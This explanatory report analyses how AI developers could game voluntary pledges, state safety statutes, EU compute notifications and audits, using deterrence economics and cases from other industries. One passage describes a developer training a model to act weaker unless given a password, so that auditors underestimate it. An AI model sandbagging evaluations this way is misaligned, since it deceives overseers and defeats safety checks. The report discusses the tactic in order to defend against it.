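# Can AI developers game their own safety declarations and compute attestations?

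## What do AI developers declare, to whom, and who checks it?

Companies that build advanced AI models describe the dangers they tested for and the safeguards they applied, and they tell regulators how much computing power they used for training. Buyers of the specialised chips used for training tell sellers and governments where the chips will go. Most of these statements are self-attestations, meaning that the party that has to comply makes the statement and nobody outside checks it before a government, a customer or the public accepts it. An income-tax return is also a self-attestation, but the tax office can usually compare it with records from employers and banks.

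A recent agreement shows how much a short declaration can leave out. On 3 December 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If one of them announced on 31 December that it had done so, a reader judging the announcement would still need to know which auditor the company hired and on what terms, which models the auditor could examine and for how long, what it tested for, what it found, and whether the company may keep the findings to itself. The announcement could be true even if the answers to these questions were discouraging.

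### Lies, half-truths, changed promises and mistakes

A safety declaration is any statement by a developer about the risks of its models or the safeguards it applies, whether a pledge, a published policy, a model report or a legal filing. Gaming a requirement means meeting its wording, or its measured test, while defeating its purpose. A developer can do this by lying, but also without stating anything false. Trading is the transfer of a permission, credit or certificate to another party for payment, lawfully or not. None of the instruments described below gives a developer anything it could sell, so for now the question of trading applies only to proposals.

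People who accuse developers of gaming often conflate four situations that call for different responses. Suppose a developer says, "An outside laboratory tested this model for biological-weapons risk before release." If no laboratory did, the statement is false. If a laboratory had two days with an earlier, weaker version of the model, the statement is true but misleading. The developer might also have promised such tests for every model and later withdrawn the promise. People who relied on the promise have lost something, but the developer did not lie if it meant the promise when it made it. Finally, if the laboratory's test had a fault that nobody noticed, the developer made an honest error. The statutes below treat these cases differently.

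### Three families of declaration

Safety statements include the voluntary pledges that companies sign together, often at a government's invitation. They also include safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A framework is mostly about future conduct, so a developer can abandon it without having lied. That isn't possible with a system card, because it mostly describes work already done.

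In training-compute reports, developers state how much arithmetic they used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, one H100 would take over 300 years to reach the EU threshold, while ten thousand would take less than twelve days to reach it and just under four months to reach the state threshold.

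Legislators like compute thresholds partly because developers can tell in advance when a model will reach one. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the EU drafters' reasoning that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and that the developer allocates the computing power up front. It is harder to determine how developers arrive at the figure and who could tell if they misreported it.

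The remaining family of declarations covers who receives or uses AI chips. These come from buyers and sellers more than from developers as such. A seller may have to run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to establish who its customer is and what the purchase is for, and the buyer's answers are then the declaration. Export-control law governs most of this, and none of the five instruments below deals with it. Statements about chips and statements about training compute are both compute attestations. When the chip itself produces a signature as evidence, this is called hardware attestation.

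### Voluntary pledges: Seoul and the White House Accord

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, around the time of an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them, and shows that other organisations had joined by February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the signatories "commit not to develop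 or deploy a model or system at all".

This promise depends almost entirely on the company's own judgement, though it is strongly worded. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether its model has crossed them. The drafters added that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, but they didn't say who should assess it. Signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and adherence, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this commitment by saying so.

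The Seoul text also lets companies change their promised approaches, which "may evolve" provided that the companies give their reasons in public updates. The stated outcomes (identify and manage risks, be accountable, be transparent) stay fixed, but they are general enough to fit very different frameworks.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft had both signed in Seoul, but Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

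The Accord has four layers. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these internal controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the controls and receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

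The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a minimal set of controls works as designed, and the signatories would still have complied with the text.

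The Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS reported that it also carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. Trump called it "morally binding". The December meeting added deadlines, which at least make it possible to notice when one is missed. CNA reported that, besides hiring an auditor by the end of 2026, the companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

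The Accord says only that codifying its steps into law may make sense "over time", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) noted. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argued that such voluntary commitments can still come to shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Those expectations could matter if someone later sued a developer for negligence, but this is a prediction about courts and gives regulators nothing to enforce today.

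Separately, in June 2026, Executive Order 14409 instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for US government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). This comes closer to an outside check than anything in the Accord, though Crowell & Moring described this arrangement as voluntary too.

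### The American statutes

California's Senate Bill 53 made publishing a safety framework, previously a custom, a legal duty. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

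A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The Act lists ten topics the framework must address, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of third parties and the security of unreleased models, but the company decides what to commit to under each. The company must also publish a transparency report with every new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though the Act doesn't require any minimum involvement.

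Frontier developers may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their own framework. The ban therefore covers statements that are true but misleading. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect honest mistakes but perhaps not careless ones. A company may change its commitments if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Breaking the current framework is a separate violation.

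The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but they cannot be fined under the Act for doing so. The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The ban therefore does not cover false claims about a model's everyday reliability.

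Under the law's wording, the same is true of a false figure for training compute. A large developer that stayed silent about a model above the threshold would be liable for failing to publish the required documents, but someone would first have to establish that the model was above the threshold. The legislature seems to have seen this difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology, which recommends updates to the definitions each year, to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

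The ban on false statements extends beyond the documents that SB 53 requires. If a large developer falsely announced that it had carried out the Accord's audit of its biosecurity controls, the announcement would plausibly be a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk. The developer could then be liable in California even though the Accord has no penalties. A court would have to confirm that reading.

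Earlier versions of the law were tougher. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that include the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 requires no individual's signature. The April 2024 text of a predecessor bill that Newsom vetoed later that year, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

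New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same ban on false statements, with the same exemption. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reported that the amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

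New York goes further than California in a few places. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of its approach. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts and contains no safety claims. The penalty for leaving false information in it uncorrected is $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which are missing, and it may write further reporting rules.

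### The European notification

The EU's notification duty mainly concerns compute. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider supplies the information that demonstrates this.

Providers have little reason to send a false notification of this kind, since it brings them further obligations. They may instead be tempted not to notify, or to report a compute figure just under the threshold. The European Commission may designate a model itself if it "becomes aware" of one that nobody has notified. The Commission has explained that it can also designate models on other grounds, including their capabilities and number of users. A low compute figure therefore does not guarantee that a model will avoid designation.

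A provider above the threshold may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the model keeps its classification. This is the only point in the five instruments where a public authority judges a developer's claim before the developer benefits from it.

The EU's fines can be much larger than the American ones. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that infringe the rules or supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the ceiling would be $600 million, six hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Negligence is enough for a fine. Providers may also sign a code of practice,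 a voluntary document on how to meet the Act's duties, and the Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

| Instrument | What the developer declares | Who receives it | Who verifies it before it counts | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024, voluntary) | A safety framework with risk thresholds, and how the company applies it | The public; trusted actors such as home governments for sensitive detail | Nobody | Nothing under the commitments themselves |
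| White House Accord (2026, voluntary) | That the four layers of controls and audits are in place | A committee of the company's own board receives the audit reports; no duty to publish them | No public authority; an external auditor working with the company assesses the controls | Nothing under the Accord itself |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A framework, a report with each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, safety incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
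| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation, for large frontier developers only; $1,000 a day for false ownership or contact details left uncorrected |
| EU AI Act, notification duty and code of practice | That a model has met or will meet the systemic-risk condition (10^25 FLOP); any argument for an exception | The European Commission | Nobody for the notification; the Commission for the exception | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

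### Checks after the fact

With few exceptions, a declaration counts as soon as the developer makes it, and any checking comes later. The Commission has the strongest powers to check. It can demand documents and information, and it can require access to a model to evaluate it. A provider that refuses faces the same maximum fine as one that misleads. The American statutes contain no comparable power to require access to a model, although Illinois now requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

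California relies more on people inside the companies, who may know that a published statement is false when no outsider could. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for critical safety risks who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. The RAISE Act has no equivalent chapter.

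The public will see little of this. Both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from their public-records laws, and California also exempts employees' reports. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly account of the employee reports, but it will be anonymised and aggregated. Readers may therefore learn that employees disputed some declarations, but not which ones.

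## When does a false or empty declaration pay?

Because most checking comes after the fact, a developer that makes a false declaration benefits first and is penalised later, if at all. Economists' standard approach to such a choice comes from Gary Becker's 1968 essay on crime, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, and it applies easily to a company deciding what to say about its models.

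### Setting the gain against the expected penalty

Call the firm's gain from a false declaration G. With probability p, someone catches the firm and a sanction follows. The firm then pays a fine, F, and loses business worth R because its reputation suffers. It keeps G either way, since nobody can undo an early release. On average, the false declaration pays when

G > p(F + R)

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. This version assumes a risk-neutral firm, which treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $10 million. Becker's own formula allows for other attitudes to risk. A firm that dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine than to an equal percentage rise in the probability of paying it, while a firm that enjoys risk responds more to the rise in probability.

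As an illustration, suppose a developer has promised 30 days of outside testing before each release, but skips the testing and announces that it took place. Each day of delay would have cost $10 million in profit, so G is $300 million. Assume for now that R is zero and p is 0.2.

If the maximum fine is $1 million, as it is for one violation in California, the expected penalty is $0.2 million, and the gain is 1,500 times as large. Better enforcement wouldn't deter the firm, because even if it were certain to pay the fine, it would come out $299 million ahead. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million. The expected penalty is then $120 million, which is still less than the $300 million gain. This fine deters only if p, the probability of paying it, is at least 0.5.

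That requirement is hard to meet. Someone has to notice the false statement and find proof, an authority has to decide to act, and a court may have to agree. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of happening, p is only about 0.06. Authorities may also impose less than the maximum penalty.

Reputation can make up the difference if the loss is large enough. Rearranging the inequality, R must be at least G/p − F:

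| Probability of a sanction (p) | R needed if the fine is $1 million | R needed if the fine is $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $5,999 million | $5,400 million |
| 0.1 | $2,999 million | $2,400 million |
| 0.2 | $1,499 million | $900 million |
| 0.5 | $599 million | Nothing |

With a probability of 0.2 and the small fine, the firm would have to expect to lose about $1.5 billion in profit, or 7.5% of a year's turnover. A loss that large is conceivable if the firm's customers pay for trustworthiness, but much less so if they hardly notice the scandal.

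Becker concluded that if offenders respond only to p multiplied by F, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. This is because catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. He noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A legislature that caps the fine far below the gain rules out this policy of rare but enormous fines.

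### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The inequality assumes that a false statement can be discovered. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) include the case where the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, so no message conveys any information. If a regulator permits a release whenever the developer calls its model safe, developers with unsafe models will make that claim as readily as developers with safe ones, and the regulator will learn nothing from it.

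A developer's declaration can be informative when the developer and the regulator want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender then reports a range containing the true value instead of the exact value. To illustrate with a small example based on their model, suppose a model's risk score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants one day of delay per point, the developer wants ten days fewer, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its preferred delay. An exact score wouldn't be credible, because the developer would gain by understating it. But the developer can credibly say "below 70" or "above 70", and the regulator responds with the average of the range, which is 35 or 85 days. A developer with a score of exactly 70 wants 60 days, which is equally far from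 both. With any lower score it prefers 35 days, and with any higher score it prefers 85, so it has no reason to lie.

If the developer wants only two days fewer than the regulator, up to five such grades are possible. If it wants at least 25 days fewer, even the crude two-way message stops working. So a vague declaration may be the most precise one that a company with somewhat different interests can credibly make, and isn't always a sign of bad faith. A developer that would suffer badly from a disaster shares some interests with the regulator, which is one reason not to dismiss unverified declarations altogether.

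### When silence gives the answer away

The situation is very different if outsiders can check whatever the company chooses to say. In Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a seller offers a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A seller who says nothing presumably has an empty box. Because buyers reason this way, the seller does best to disclose the true number, even as a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

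Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and gave a regulated firm facing a regulator as one application. He called the receiver's best attitude "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that a firm withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. A reader could apply this to a developer that reports outside testing "before release" without saying how long it lasted, since a developer that had allowed a month would probably have said so.

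This reasoning depends on several conditions. Milgrom assumed that disclosure costs nothing and that the receiver can tell when the firm is withholding something. The claim must also be precise enough to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's claim to have "industry-leading safeguards" has the same problem.

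Silence also fails to expose bad news when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows, as Hummel, Morgan and Stocken showed in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. A developer that publishes no result on biological weapons may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warned that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They also listed legitimate reasons for keeping quiet, such as protecting trade secrets and not helping malicious users. A sceptical reader therefore can't safely assume the worst whenever a developer says nothing.

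In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik described cheap talk and checkable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A system card can contain both. Other researchers can try to reproduce a score on a public test, but they can't do the same with the statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A legal ban on false statements penalizes lying about the score but does much less about the statement of acceptability.

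### When checking is expensive

Outsiders may not check a claim even when they could, because checking costs money. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties, only one of whom sees how a project turned out. The other can learn the truth only through an audit, which the informed party pays for, and they agree in advance when an audit will happen. The best fixed rule resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender inspects the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to make the agreed payment. Similarly, an insurer inspects the damage only when the customer files a claim.

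In both cases the audit falls on the person who asks for relief, who is also the one tempted to lie. The EU's procedure for developers who argue that their model poses no systemic risk works the same way. Most safety declarations lack this check. A developer benefits from declaring "We have tested this model and it is fit for release," and the claim usually counts without an audit.

Townsend also found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. In the worked example, if audits always revealed the truth and the firm stood to lose $3 billion, auditing one release in ten at random would be enough. If the firm stood to lose $600 million, the auditor would have to audit one in two.

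These figures depend on Townsend's assumption that an audit makes no errors. If an auditor examines half of all releases but recognises only half of the false declarations among them, p is 0.25. An auditor could miss false declarations for technical reasons. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposed licensing advanced models in a similar way to aircraft certification, pointed out that a developer could train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the user enters a password. The developer could then show the auditor something less capable than what it deploys. The paper therefore suggested that a regulator repeat some of the developer's experiments without revealing beforehand which ones. An auditor may also have commercial reasons to look less hard, especially if the developer chose the auditor and can replace it after a critical report.

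### Policies that exist mainly on paper

The discussion so far has treated the firm as a single decision-maker calculating whether to lie. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations can end up with empty policies without anyone making such a calculation. Organisations adopt the offices and procedures that people around them regard as proper, because this earns them legitimacy and support. When the procedures get in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps the two separate and avoids checking too closely whether they match. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

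Suppose a developer sets up a safety committee because governments and customers expect one. The committee meets and keeps minutes, but product managers fix the release date before the committee has seen any test results. The developer can truthfully declare that a committee reviews every model. It pays for the meetings but avoids the much larger cost of letting the committee delay a release. Because the declaration is true, the risk of a fine is close to zero. An empty declaration can therefore be profitable where a lie wouldn't be, and everyone involved may believe the company takes safety seriously. Outsiders would learn more from asking whether the committee has ever changed a release decision than from reading its terms of reference.

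Gains and penalties may also fall on different people. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch receives it this year, while shareholders pay the fine several years later. Lying can then benefit the manager even if the company can expect to lose money from it. Personal certification under penalty of perjury, which California's legislators considered in 2024, would have put some of the risk on the person who signed.

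### Why honesty can still be the better bet

A large lie stays hidden only if many people keep quiet. If n employees know that a declaration is false and each independently has a probability w of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − w)^n. With w at just 1%, ten informed employees give a probability of about 10%, and seventy give slightly more than the 50% at which the $600 million fine began to deter. Independence is a generous assumption because colleagues influence one another, and a company can also restrict who knows. But one person can be enough. *Certified Safe* recounts that Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light after an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told regulators. Protecting such employees raises p without adding inspectors. It helps less against empty declarations, because they contain no false statement for an employee to report.

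Repeated dealings add to R. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes a 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to earn good margins on future sales. A developer that makes $500 million a year from cautious business customers, and would lose them for three years after a scandal, has $1.5 billion at stake. In the worked example, that would be just enough to deter it, even with the $1 million fine. But this works only if customers find out, can switch suppliers and care about the matter. A firm that buys a coding assistant suffers directly when the assistant writes bad code, but it may stay with a developer that exaggerated its tests for biological weapons. Most of the people such a weapon would harm are not customers. Reputation should therefore protect claims about everyday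 quality better than claims about catastrophic risk.

Published promises can also create liability beyond the AI statutes. In the United States, a company that makes an announcement in bad faith may face penalties under securities anti-fraud rules, and customers may have a claim if their contracts refer to the promise. The resulting liability could exceed a statutory fine of $1 million. But this risk also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make promises smaller or vaguer. Kolt and colleagues suggested shielding developers from liability arising from honest reporting while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. For voluntary schemes, they proposed something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they took part in good faith.

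Finally, some managers and employees don't want to deceive anyone. Becker allowed for this by counting willingness to commit an illegal act among the things that determine how many offences a person commits. Suppose lying costs the firm M in resignations, recruitment problems and bad conscience. The firm bears M whether or not any outsider finds out, so M isn't multiplied by p, and lying pays only if G > p(F + R) + M. With p at 0.2, an M of $50 million deters as much as adding $250 million to the fine.

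### What rivals do to the gain

Much of the temptation to make a false declaration comes from competition. The figure of $300 million assumed that the developer never recovers the profit it loses during a delay. This is realistic if a competitor will overtake the model on a fixed date, no matter when the model is released. If customers would wait, the delay costs much less. For example, if the model earns $10 million a day for a year and those earnings start 30 days later, the developer loses about $30 million at an interest rate of 10%. The expected EU fine of $120 million is then more than enough to deter it.

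What each developer believes about the others also matters. In another example with invented numbers, two developers have both promised a 30-day test. If both keep the promise, each loses $50 million from the later start. If only one keeps it, that developer loses $300 million as customers move to its rival, which gains $100 million. If neither keeps it, their sales are the same as if they had promised nothing. Skipping the test therefore leaves a developer $150 million better off if its rival keeps the promise, and $300 million better off if its rival breaks it.

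With an expected penalty of $200 million, a developer will cheat if it thinks the chance of its rival cheating is above one in three, and wait if it thinks the chance is lower. If both cheat, each can expect to lose $200 million in penalties, compared with $50 million if both had waited. Mutual suspicion could lead them both to cheat even though neither wants that outcome. Kolt and colleagues saw a similar obstacle to voluntary reporting, since developers may hold back unless they are assured that competitors will accept the same exposure. An inspection that convinces each developer of the other's honesty could therefore help even if the fine stays the same.

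*Certified Safe* argued that firms may have strong incentives to evade rules as they get closer to immensely valuable AI. A company that expects its next model to secure a lasting lead has less reason to worry about its reputation three years later. Competition can also discourage false claims, because rivals have the expertise to test each other's public models and a motive to expose what they find. However, a developer with secrets of its own may hold back to avoid being exposed in return.

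### Conditions that can be tested

If this reasoning is right, gaming should be more common under some conditions than others, and experience in other industries can show whether it is. For any given declaration, the questions to ask are:

1. What does the declaration unlock? Expect more gaming if a release, a sale or an exemption depends on it than if it serves only as publicity.
2. How vague is it? A number, a date or a named test can turn out to be false. Expect outright lies about these to be rarer than empty statements about "robust" safeguards.
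3. Who can check it? Expect more gaming if nobody outside the company can examine the model, the records or the chips.
4. How likely is detection, and how much would it cost the company? Past sanctions and lost contracts are better evidence than the maximum fine in a statute.
5. Who picks the checker? Expect fewer critical findings if the company can choose, pay and replace its auditor.
6. Do developers believe that their rivals cheat? Expect promises to weaken in several companies at about the same time if they do.

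## What happens in other industries when firms are taken at their word?

Chemical manufacturers, defence contractors, taxpayers and carmakers have made declarations that somebody later compared with the facts. If the economic reasoning about false declarations is right, these comparisons should show more gaming where nobody else could check the claim, and less where getting caught was likely and had serious consequences.

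### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The worst single event was the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The public made little distinction between chemical companies, so the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, looked for a collective remedy. In October 1989 it created Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

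Members committed themselves to ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), pointed out that the codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the members graded their own progress and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No third party had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

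Membership didn't bring a licence or a contract. King and Lenox thought it worked more like informal insurance, since after an accident a company could cite its membership as evidence that it hadn't been careless. If so, the companies with the most to fear from an accident would be especially keen to join.

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The factories compile these figures themselves, but they are legally required to do so in a form that allows comparison. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility would normally emit for its size and branch of the industry. They counted a facility as dirty for its type if it emitted more than this.

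Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than similar companies or belonged to a more polluting branch of the industry. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than two. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so an industry association could have truthfully cited that progress even though its programme may have contributed little to it.

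The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they started out dirtier. On the measure that compares each firm with others in its branch, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. Most members had joined at the outset, so that test had few changes of membership to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and looked dirtier as a result. King and Lenox called the support for slower improvement weak, but they were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster.

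Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper on industrial accidents, they estimated that participation cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two thirds. The same unverified promises seem to have reduced accidents but not pollution. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and attracts press coverage, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions and may never notice them.

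King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body of American nuclear operators. According to Joseph Rees, whose work they drew on, the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less because the government regulated their business, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute, which knew the plants well, twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Commission, which could then inspect for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

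Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because companies that promise reform under threat care mainly about avoiding punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records followed through least, which is a problem for any policy that relies on self-regulation to reform them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace ordinary enforcement.

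These are correlations, since nobody assigned the threats or the inspections at random. They suggest that a threat at the time of signing affects who signs and why, which Becker's expected penalty leaves out. Surveillance fits his simple model because it raises the probability of detection.

The chemical industry eventually changed its programme. An industry representative responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes tend to have pressure from outside groups or a threat of government regulation, a clear and impartial way of judging compliance, and a forum for revising the rules.

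### Defence contractors marking their own security

Responsible Care brought its members goodwill, whereas companies that sell to the US Department of Defense (DoD) have had to make a statement about cybersecurity to do business at all. This is the closest parallel to a buyer or developer who gains access to something based on an attestation.

Contractors often hold unclassified information that a foreign government would like to have, such as technical drawings. Their contracts require them to protect it according to NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version that has governed most contracts contains 110 requirements, covering areas such as user authentication, incident response and the handling of storage media. For the first few years, a contractor in effect declared its compliance by signing the contract.

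In 2019, at the Secretary of Defense's request, the DoD Office of Inspector General audited whether contractors were doing what they had agreed to do. The office noted that 126 contractors had reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The auditors selected 26 contractors, of which nine had contracts they could evaluate, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls*, a summary by NDIA, a defence industry association. These contractors had not consistently put the required security controls in place, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process for verifying whether contractors used the controls.

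The nine contractors weren't chosen at random, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate for an industry of many thousands. The finding about the government is more solid, because it doesn't depend on the sample in the same way. The department had written a detailed standard and put it into contracts, but hadn't checked whether contractors followed it.

From 30 November 2020, an interim rule required contractors to have a numerical score for their compliance. A contractor starts with 110 points and deducts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is minus 203. Most contractors still assessed themselves and entered the result in a government database. They needed a recent score to win a contract, but not a high one, so an honest contractor with a poor score could remain eligible. However, it would have been stating in writing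 that it did not yet meet a standard its contract already required.

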